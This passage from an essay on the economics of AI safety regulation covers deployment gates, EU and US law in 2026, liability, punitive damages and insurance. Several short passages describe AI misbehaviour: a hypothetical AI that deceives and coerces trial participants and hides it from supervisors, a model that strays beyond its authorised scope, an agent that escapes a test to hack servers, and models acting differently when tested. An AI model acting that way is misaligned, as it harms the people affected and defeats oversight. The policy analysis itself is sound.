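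Drug approval shows the drawbacks of a gate more clearly. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), withheld approval of thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug is effective, in addition to proof that it is safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this requirement cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and he found little sign that the average drug had improved. The law may account for only part of the fall, because fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

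Some of the delay seems to have added little safety. From 1992 the FDA charged companies fees and used the money to hire more reviewers. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the resulting faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons cost no more than about 56,000. An AI regulator should likewise have enough staff to review models quickly. Delay would matter more for AI models than for drugs that sell for a decade, because a year's wait could outlast a model's commercial life.

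### Who should have to meet the standard

Often one company trains a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak safety standard for the second company can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, the general developer brings the technology to safety level *β*₀ at a cost of *c*₀*β*₀². The specialist then raises it to *β*₁ at a cost of *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)². Customers pay *rβ*₁, so safer products earn more, and the general developer receives a share *δ* of this. The profits are:

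- General developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²
- Specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Suppose *r* is 4, both cost factors are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit of safety. The product reaches level 2, and each company earns 4 and spends 1, for a profit of 3.

Now the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 1.6. The product already exceeds this, but the rule makes it less safe. The general developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to reach 1.6 alone to comply. The general developer's profit rises to 3.2, while the specialist's falls to 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market. With these numbers, any standard between 1.5 and 2 has this effect.

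If the government instead requires the general developer to reach 1.2 and the specialist to reach 2.4, each adds 1.2 and earns 3.36. The product is safer and both companies are better off than without regulation. Each would have done more without the law if it could have relied on the other to do the same, and the law provides that assurance. In the full model, the companies also bargain over the revenue and choose performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring also occurs there in a wide range of cases where the general developer would have spent something on safety and the specialist makes a profit.

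The model assumes that customers pay for safety and that the regulator can measure it perfectly. But customers rarely pay to prevent harm to other people. If a general-purpose AI developer spends nothing on preventing such harm, it has nothing to cut, so the backfire effect should matter most for faults that users notice. Still, the result is a good reason not to regulate only the companies that adapt AI models.

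### Private inspectors and how to pay them

A government may lack the expertise to check safety itself. In a *regulatory market*, it sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one to show that they meet the targets. Competition among the regulators is meant to produce better tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han study how a government should pay these regulators in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), using a model in which companies see how thorough their regulator is before deciding how safe to be.

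Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch does not give them a lasting reason to inspect thoroughly. Suppose thorough inspection costs 1 per company and the bounty is 3. If regulators invest in good tests, the companies notice and behave safely. The regulators then catch nobody and lose 1 on each company they inspect, so they stop investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

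Bova and his co-authors recommend always paying the regulator unless it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. A thorough regulator with well-behaved companies then receives 3 and keeps 2 after paying for inspection. A lax regulator whose companies are unsafe gets nothing once the government discovers the failure. This "vigilant" payment rewards the regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour, but it works only if the government can discover failures that the regulator missed. Otherwise the lax regulator also receives 3, without paying for inspection.

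In the model, a gate can also slow companies down for little benefit when the risk of disaster is low. Nobody knows that risk in advance, so Bova and colleagues advise against very generous payments unless the harm to outsiders could be large. These results come from a simulation of simple strategies and have not been tested in a real market.

### Opening the gate gradually

Regulators can allow partial deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a powerful technology that spreads through many sectors of the economy while society learns whether it is dangerous. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually speeding up as confidence in its safety grows. If the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption, because more would be lost if the technology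 spread before people discovered it was dangerous.

A limited release may be better than both a ban and a full release when people can learn whether a system is safe only by using it. In an invented example, a system would bring benefits of 10 a year for two years but has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, full use in the first year causes damage of 60 before anyone finds out and withdraws it.

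- Full release: 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6
- Release to a tenth of users in the first year: 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 7.8
- No release: 0

Staged release to a tenth of users assumes that this group would be large enough to reveal the fault and that a tenth of the use causes a tenth of the damage. A single user could start a biological attack, so staged release works better against frequent, limited harms than against rare catastrophes.

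Acemoglu and Lensman also find that regulating all sectors alike helps but generally doesn't produce the best outcome. A regulator could let a model write advertising copy while requiring a stronger safety case before it runs a power station.

### What the law required in December 2026

By early December 2026, European and American law required the largest AI developers to report a good deal about safety, but rarely to prove that a system was safe before releasing it.

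The European Commission can block a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, but providers don't need its permission to release one. Providers have had documentation duties since August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

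An EU code of practice comes closer to making deployment conditional on safety. Signatories that develop the riskiest models commit to a framework meant to keep systemic risks "acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. But each developer applies the standard to its own model, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers may show compliance with the law in other ways.

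The EU has one narrow rule that works much like a gate. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the practical question for general image tools is whether the safeguards are adequate and the provider can show it. The provider may choose among measures such as cleaning the training data and filtering outputs, and no official has to approve the system first. A provider that breaks the rule risks the penalties for prohibited practices, which Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts at up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Legislators may have been able to agree on the rule because the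 harm is much easier to specify than a catastrophe.

Broader requirements will apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028. For now, the EU supervises the developers of general-purpose models more closely than most of the companies that adapt those models, which Laufer and his co-authors consider safer than the reverse.

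New York enacted something close to a general requirement that developers show safety before deployment, then removed it before it took effect. The first version of its RAISE Act, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* dates to December 2025, barred large developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

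The amending text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the prohibition with duties to write and publish. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must maintain a safety framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. It must also file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, but the statement covers matters such as its owners and contact details. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, including for breaking its own framework, so the release conditions a company sets for itself become legally enforceable. But the company can lower its standard if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

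Under the engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish much the same summaries as in New York and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and the other transparency rules, and reports any departures. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted law kept the audits, which begin in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Some press coverage overstates the law. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026), for example, describes it as forcing the largest companies to prove their systems safe before release.

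The bill also forbids companies from tying the auditor's pay to the audit's result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a favorable report, but in Bova et al.'s model, a flat payment gives inspectors no reason to invest in better tests. Illinois could come closer to the vigilant payment by making auditors return their fee if they missed a violation they should have found.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a fair objection to a law that lists required safeguards, but a weaker one to a deployment rule that sets a level of safety and leaves the method open, although officials would still have to revise the tests. Congress has considered requiring evaluations before release and creating powers to shut systems down, but none of these proposals is law, according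 to Tam's *United States*. One pending House bill could remove state duties on transparency and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though one of the bill's sponsors says that more protective state laws would stand.

### Gates that companies set for themselves

Where the law doesn't require proof of safety, a company may still refuse to release a model that fails the company's own tests. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies released the models after the extra safety work, as the laboratory does with Q and R under a ceiling of 1.

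A company can also weaken its own safety requirement when it becomes hard to meet. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new rule therefore does not require a pause when a rival is close, which is when a company is most tempted to release too early.

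In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is a considerable effort, but work of this kind often applies known methods, and customers want reliable and private products anyway. The move may have made Anthropic's systems safer without producing much new safety research.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 looks more like a gate. According to Reuters, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company gave up sales, at least for a time, so its standard had some force. But shelving a model only delays its release unless the company then works on the fault, which is more likely if it has stated what evidence would justify a release. A safety case could state this, and OpenAI published a post on safety cases the same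 month.

Keeping a model from the public also doesn't stop a company from using it internally. The laws in New York and Illinois define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so in-house use doesn't count. Some voluntary frameworks are broader. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), for example, allows development and use only when the developer deems the risk acceptable.

The gap could undo the gate's effect on the laboratory. Suppose that using R in-house, to speed up the laboratory's own research, brings 5 of R's 6 units of profit and 5 of its 7 units of harm. The ceiling of 1 applies only if the laboratory releases R. The laboratory earns 8 if it does Q and releases R, but 9 if it skips Q and keeps R in-house. In the second case, outside harm rises by 4 instead of 1, and social value is 5 instead of 7. In general, the laboratory will keep R in-house whenever releasing it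 would add less profit than the 2 units lost on Q.

Extending the requirement to internal use would remove this incentive, but the regulator would have to know which models a company is running and what for. Unlike a public release, internal use may be known only to the company's staff. New York and Illinois will require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A model may have been in use for weeks before a summary arrives, and officials will have only the developer's own account of it.

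## Liability for harm as a reason to invest in safety research

Liability can cover a model that a company uses only in-house, because it arises from an injury. An outsider who is harmed by the model and can trace the harm to the company can sue, even if no official knows the model exists. A developer that expects such lawsuits has a reason to pay for any research that prevents them.

### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

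Under *negligence*, someone who causes harm pays for it only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, they pay even if they were careful. US courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain very dangerous even when done carefully. Under either rule, the victim normally receives *compensatory damages*, which cover the loss. US courts can add *punitive damages* to punish the defendant and deter others, but they generally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct.

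Strict liability resembles the ideal charge on harm, except that a court measures the harm afterwards instead of an official forecasting it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains why liability may suit AI better than a tax. Officials can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, the risk that one decision adds is hard to estimate in advance, but victims will more often be able to trace the harm to a particular system and its developer.

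A negligence rule gives developers much less reason to do research. Suppose a system would cause expected harm of 14 without precautions. The usual precautions cost 1 and reduce the expected harm to 10. The developer could spend another 3 to find a better method that reduces the harm to 4.

| Developer's choice | Spending | Remaining harm | Total cost under negligence | Total cost under strict liability |
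|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Usual precautions | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Usual precautions and research | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Under negligence, the developer takes only the usual precautions, because a court will then excuse it from paying for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it must pay for that harm too, so research that reduces the harm saves it money. Negligence can even discourage safety research, because once a better method exists, courts may decide that reasonable care includes using it. The developer would then have funded research that made its own duties stricter.

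Negligence law also has little effect on whether a developer releases a system. A plaintiff has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and American courts don't usually count staying off the market as one. A laboratory could therefore release R, the larger training run, with all the usual safeguards and pay no damages for the 7 units of harm it still causes.

Weil adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Some people worry that strict liability would discourage innovation that benefits everyone. Weil replies that governments can subsidise those benefits directly, which would be better targeted than exempting developers from liability for the harm they cause.

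### Strict liability applied to the three projects

In practice, some victims never discover what harmed them, and others can't prove it or settle for less than they lost. Suppose the laboratory pays damages equal to half the harm it causes others.

| Project | Private gain before liability | Change in damages owed | Private gain after liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, a training method | +4 | −0.5 | +4.5 |
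| Q, an auditing tool | −2 | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| R, a larger training run | +6 | +3.5 | +2.5 |

The laboratory now takes on Q, although nobody has had to classify it as safety research or even know that it exists. It still carries out R because it pays for only half of the harm R causes. With all three projects, social value is 7. If courts doubled the damages, the laboratory would drop R and social value would rise to the full 8. But courts would have to know what share of harm goes uncompensated, and that share probably differs a good deal between a crashed car and a leaked password.

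Q is worth doing for the laboratory only if it reduces damages that the laboratory itself would owe. Suppose half of the harm Q prevents would have come from other companies' systems. The laboratory would then save 1.25 in damages instead of 2.5 and lose 0.75 on the project, so it would not do it. Weil accepts that safety research is partly a public good and would fund it through prizes and other subsidies.

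Liability also misses harm that arises because rivals learn from a laboratory's work. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta liable, because the causal chain is too long. The capability externality of safety research often works the same way. P removes 5 units of harm and adds 4 by speeding up capability. Suppose those 4 units all arise at rivals who learned the method. Even if a court charged the laboratory for all the harm the court could trace to it, P would be worth 9 to the laboratory and 5 to society. The laboratory would still make the right choice. But if faster capability did 12 units of harm, P would leave society 3 units worse off, and the laboratory would still gain 9.

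Liability does not require anyone to label research as safety or capability, but entanglement still limits its effectiveness. It works best when a project's good and bad effects both show up in the developer's own systems.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Weil was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who had argued that tort law, the body of law behind such claims, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, partly because it can't deal with very large harms. Weil agrees that current law has this limit, and his main proposal aims to remove it.

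His argument begins with disasters after which victims could not collect full damages. Suppose a system has a 0.2 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $2 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is only $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm. If the disaster also brought down the courts, the developer would pay nothing. If much of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters, ordinary damages will leave developers taking too much risk, even if they reliably pay for small accidents.

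Courts must therefore collect damages before the disaster happens, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse. Weil's example is an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. The developers were lucky that this behavior came to light in a drug trial, and when they released the system they could not have been confident that the harm would be so limited.

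Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion disaster. Dividing the expected harm of $2 billion among the 100 plaintiffs gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Weil gives the general formula in a forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

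*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the system, so *C*ₚ / *C*ₜ is the plaintiff's share. *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only a tenth. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm.

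The last fraction directs more of the money to the injuries that are most informative about the danger. Suppose 50 of the 100 participants were deceived, with an *E*ₚ of 1, and the other 50 received a wrong dose because of an arithmetic error, with an *E*ₚ of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so each deceived participant receives about $33.3 million and each of the others about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but the developer has more to gain from research on deception than from improving arithmetic.

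### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

The calculation depends heavily on *N*. If the plaintiffs' expert puts the risk of disaster at 0.2 percent and the defendant's expert puts it at 0.002 percent, the award per plaintiff is either $20 million or $200,000. Weil would have evaluators break the risk into pathways. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is able to cause a given disaster, and another the chance that it would do so if able. If those chances were 10 percent and 2 percent, the risk from that pathway would be 0.2 percent. The sum of the pathway risks is a lower bound on the total risk, since the evaluators will have missed some pathways.

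He also replies that every policy towards AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. That is true when the regulator runs a deployment gate, because officials then have to forecast failures. But part of this advantage is lost under his formula, because *N* is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of release. The jury may use the accident to decide which pathways to examine, but not to raise its estimate of their probability. Jurors who have just heard from 100 injured people may find it hard to keep the accident from affecting that estimate.

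A second difficulty is that the US Constitution limits punitive damages. Weil concedes that courts are reluctant to award punitive damages at a high multiple of the compensation, and his example uses a multiple of 200. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy due process. At a multiple of 9, the participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages in total, or 4.5 percent of the expected harm. The Court has also ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk in a $1 trillion disaster is outside it. Weil does have some support from a 1993 case, in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage.

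Weil thinks legislation is the likelier route, and it has the further advantage that developers would know the rule before anyone was hurt. A legislature could certainly drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But it can't override the Constitution's limits on the size of awards, so this objection is more serious than he allows.​​

### Removing the warning instead of the danger

A developer that fears punitive damages could try to prevent the small accidents that lead to them without reducing the risk of disaster. Suppose the system's deception has a one in ten chance of coming to light in a way that causes $10 million of harm, and *N* is $2 billion.

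Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm but suggests that juries could work it out from the harm the system actually did, and the two give very different results. If *C*ₜ is the $10 million of actual harm, the punitive damages total $2 billion, but the developer has only a one in ten chance of paying them, so its expected bill is $200 million. It could spend $50 million on training that makes visible deception ten times rarer without making disaster any less likely. That would cut its expected bill to $20 million, so it would profit from hiding the problem.

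If *C*ₜ is instead the $1 million expected in advance, the award rises to $20 billion and the expected bill is the correct $2 billion. In theory, hiding the deception no longer helps, because the award grows as the accident becomes less likely. But after the same training the award would be $200 billion, which few companies could pay.

Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warning cases, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small harms do little about large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either. But there is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. This gives some reason to worry about both, since a system that hides its faults from testers might also hide them from customers.

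### Liability compared with bans and taxes

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) uses a mathematical model to compare liability with other instruments. Scientists in the model divide their effort between two technologies, A and B, which suit different industries. Each success raises a technology's value by one step. Either technology may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using it. Once they learn that A is harmful, the government can ban its use, ban research on it, tax its use by the amount of the harm, or make those responsible pay if harm occurs.

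Gans finds that liability is at least as good as a tax, which is at least as good as a ban on use. A research ban is the worst of the four policies, because industries go on using the harmful version they already have.

For example, suppose each step is worth 10 and the harm is 15. Using A leaves society 5 worse off after one step but 5 better off after two. A ban on use gives up this possible gain, whereas a tax or liability lets industries return to A once its benefits outweigh its harm. For the same reason, Gans finds that it can be best to put more scientists on a technology known to be harmful, particularly if the alternative may well be harmful too.

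Liability has an advantage over a tax because it also covers B, which may be harmful but hasn't yet been shown to be. Suppose A has advanced two steps and B one, and there is a one in three chance that B does the same harm as A, 15. Each is then worth 5 to society on average. A tax on proven harm leaves A worth 5 to its users and B worth 10, so it pushes users towards the untested technology. Under liability, users of B also expect that they may have to pay for its harm. If they can't pay more than the 10 they earn from B, they value it at about 6.7, which is still too high but much closer to 5.

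Gans also shows that a tax on expected harm, covering suspected harm as well as proven harm, would give the best outcome under certain conditions. Liability beats the tax only because he assumes that governments can't, for political reasons, tax a technology on suspicion. The ranking also depends on the size of the harm. If it were 25, neither version of A would be worth using, and a ban would sacrifice nothing of value. Gans therefore says that the case for prohibitions is stronger when the harm is known to be very large. His preference for liability applies mainly to harms that society can survive and learn from, and much less to the disasters that Weil's proposal is meant to address.

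### Developers who expect less harm than the regulator does

Liability leaves decisions about testing and release to the developer, so it works only as well as the developer judges the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study what happens when the developer and society judge that risk differently. If they agree about the risk and the developer can pay, charging the developer for the harm that occurs leads it to make the best choices. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less for harm and releases too much.

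Suppose a release would earn 10 and might cause harm of 100. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 20 percent, so it expects society to lose a net 10. The developer puts the chance at 5 percent, so if damages equal the harm, it expects to pay 5 and goes ahead. Damages would have to exceed 200, twice the harm, to stop the release. But damages that high would also stop a safer product with the same earnings and potential harm, whose risk everyone agrees is 6 percent. Its developer would expect to pay more than 12 to earn 10, even though the product would be worth a net 4 to society.

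The regulator could in principle adjust the charge to each developer's beliefs, but it can't observe them, and a developer required to report them would overstate its pessimism to get a lower charge. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a form of deployment gate instead. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the first release to a small group of users, then approves or withdraws the system according to the results. In their model this gives the best outcome whatever the developer believes, even if the developer couldn't pay for all the harm. They compare the gate to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026.

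Their result assumes that a trial can reveal the risk and that the regulator can undo a release. It also judges outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer is right instead, the regulator holds back a good product. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two don't disagree much. Leading AI companies probably do know much more than regulators, but also disagree with them substantially.

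In the example, a laboratory that expects only half the true harm makes the same choices under full liability as it would if it expected the full harm but had to pay for only half of it. It does all three projects, including R.

### What happened to innovation when liability rose

Companies often argue that liability discourages innovation. The evidence comes from other industries, and it is more favourable to liability than that argument suggests.

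Viscusi and Moore compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s and reported in 1993 that those with higher liability costs did more research. At the average level of liability, research spending relative to sales was about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. At very high levels, the effect became negative. They compared different firms rather than following a change in the law, so part of the link could come from inventive firms paying more for insurance because their products are new.

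Better evidence comes from medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matched major lawsuits with applications to the FDA for new products. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was under way, the defendant was about 40 percent less likely to apply in the product category at issue, and other companies in that category cut back by about half as much. Applications recovered after the lawsuits ended, and the decline did not spread to other categories.

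Although the companies introduced fewer new products, their patenting did not slow down. During lawsuits they were more likely to file patents whose titles or summaries mentioned safety or faults, and such patents made up a larger share of their total. Searching for these words is a crude way to identify safety research, but the companies had less reason to relabel other work as safety research because doing so would not earn them a subsidy. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the reported problems with devices introduced during and after lawsuits. Galasso and Luo lacked data on how much people used each device, so they couldn't measure the rate of harm directly.

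Galasso and Luo checked whether lawsuits had targeted products that were already in decline. They used a little-known FDA programme that kept 5.8 million problem reports out of the agency's public database between 1999 and 2019. Only the public reports made lawsuits more likely. When they used this difference to isolate the effect of lawsuits, the fall in new products was larger than in the simple comparison. The link between disclosure and lawsuits also matters for AI, because liability will be weak if developers can keep incidents secret.

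An earlier study shows that liability can reduce innovation when it falls on a supplier instead of the product's maker. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined the aftermath of the 1990 bankruptcy of Vitek, a maker of jaw implants. Patients could no longer collect from Vitek, so they sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Suppliers of such materials earned little from implants and began to withdraw from the whole market. Patents for other kinds of implant fell by 36 percent relative to other medical devices, while the suppliers' patenting was unaffected. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

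Galasso and Luo suggest that the same problem could arise in AI, where many small companies build on inputs from a few large ones. A developer would stop serving a medical start-up if it expected to pay more for the start-up's mistakes than it earned from its business. But DuPont had no part in designing the implants, whereas an AI developer decides how its model behaves. It makes sense to hold the developer liable for faults in the model and the start-up liable for faults in how it used the model, though courts may struggle to tell the two apart.

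### Liability law in Europe and the United States

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects too hard to prove, a court may presume them.

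The directive falls short of full strict liability, because the victim must still show, or persuade the court to presume, that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. If a laboratory published Q, and Q could reveal a hidden fault, the whole industry would lose the defence for that fault. Each company would then have more reason to use Q, but the prospect of losing the defence gives it less reason to invent such a tool.

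In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so each country's own rules still govern these claims.

The United States relies mainly on existing tort law, which differs between states. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. This defence makes certification attractive, but it removes the reason to do better than the certificate requires. If the certificate required only P, the laboratory would go back to doing P and R, and social value would fall from 7 to 4. Medical devices offer a partial precedent. In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred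 many state-law claims against devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over these devices fell.

Existing law may also miss the cases most important to Weil's proposal. For example, an AI agent might escape from a developer's test and break into another company's servers, causing $300,000 in repair costs. The loss would be small, but the agent would have exceeded its instructions in a way that could have done much more damage. The company couldn't claim under the EU directive, which compensates only individuals. In the United States it could sue for negligence, but many states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. It might also be a customer of the developer and prefer to settle privately, in which case no jury would consider the larger risk.

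## Insurance and shared liability for damages no firm could pay

A company that can't pay the full damages it owes is *judgment-proof*. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would turn down a $2 billion research project that removed the risk for a year, even though the project's benefit to society would be 50 times its cost.

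Weil proposes that courts make developers pay early for the risk of damages no firm could cover, by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents. Insurance and shared liability instead put other people's money at risk along with the developer's, which gives those people a reason to care how safe the developer's systems are.

### What a compulsory policy adds

Insurance works best when the damage would exceed what the firm is worth but an insurer could still cover it. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $25 billion in damage. The expected harm is $250 million a year, of which the start-up expects to pay $50 million. If the law requires it to carry $20 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $200 million. The start-up could still lose its own $5 billion, so its total expected cost rises to $250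 million. Research that halves the risk would have saved it $25 million a year without insurance and now saves it $125 million, provided the insurer notices the improvement and lowers the premium. The law has to compel the purchase because no start-up would otherwise pay $200 million a year to cover damages it could escape through bankruptcy.

Insurers can also inspect their customers, refuse cover to those who skip precautions, and pay for research themselves. But a customer whose losses fall on someone else has less reason to be careful, which economists call *moral hazard*. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asks when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Companies must already be taking too little care for some reason an insurer could correct, and the insurer must have an incentive to correct it. That incentive is strongest when it sells a few large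 policies against rare disasters, because it can't afford to wait and learn from claims. Trout also finds that specialised insurers do better than general ones, and that strict liability helps, since under vaguer rules an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent harm. The pollution studies he cites fit this pattern, with insurance sometimes making routine pollution worse but seeming to have reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

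Trout concludes that insurance for advanced AI could do a lot of good, but won't without a carefully designed mandate. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he had presented judgment-proofness, a firm's inability to pay the damages it owes, as the industry's main problem, and he was surprised to change his mind. The most cover any one company can buy seems to be about $20 billion, which Alphabet or Microsoft could pay without an insurer. For a company facing a $10 trillion disaster, another $20 billion of cover would raise the expected payment to victims from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. Trout now puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, the reputation that all developers share, and research whose benefits go largely to competitors.

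He would therefore require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes, with coverage of at least about $2 billion each. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. He thinks a broad mandate with coverage limits of around $100 million would achieve almost nothing.

There is a difficulty with the $2 billion, which is that a policy limit protects the insurer too. Its expected claim from a 1 percent risk is $20 million, so it would gain at most $20 million a year from research that removed the risk, while the $100 billion company would gain up to $1 billion. The case for the mandate must then be that insurers would take seriously a risk that developers neglect, or that they could organise research no developer would do alone. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.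 He states that it did not fund the article.)

### Research that competitors pay for together

Suppose a safety method would cost 10 to discover and would then save each of five developers 4 in damages. A developer that paid for it alone would lose 6, although the five together would gain 10. More competition gives each developer even less reason to pay, because the cost of discovery stays the same while each has a smaller business to protect. This is one reason Trout expects too little exploratory safety research.

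One insurer that covered all five developers would save 20 in claims for the 10 it spent. It could be a mutual, which its policyholders own, or a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers pool their money to cover a risk that none wants to cover alone. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with the more expensive pool if they don't.

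Joint insurance can get Q, the auditing tool, funded. When courts awarded damages for half of all harm, and half of the harm Q prevented would have come from other companies' systems, the laboratory saved only 1.25 in damages and would not spend 2 on Q. An insurer covering the whole industry would save 2.5, so it would pay for Q itself.

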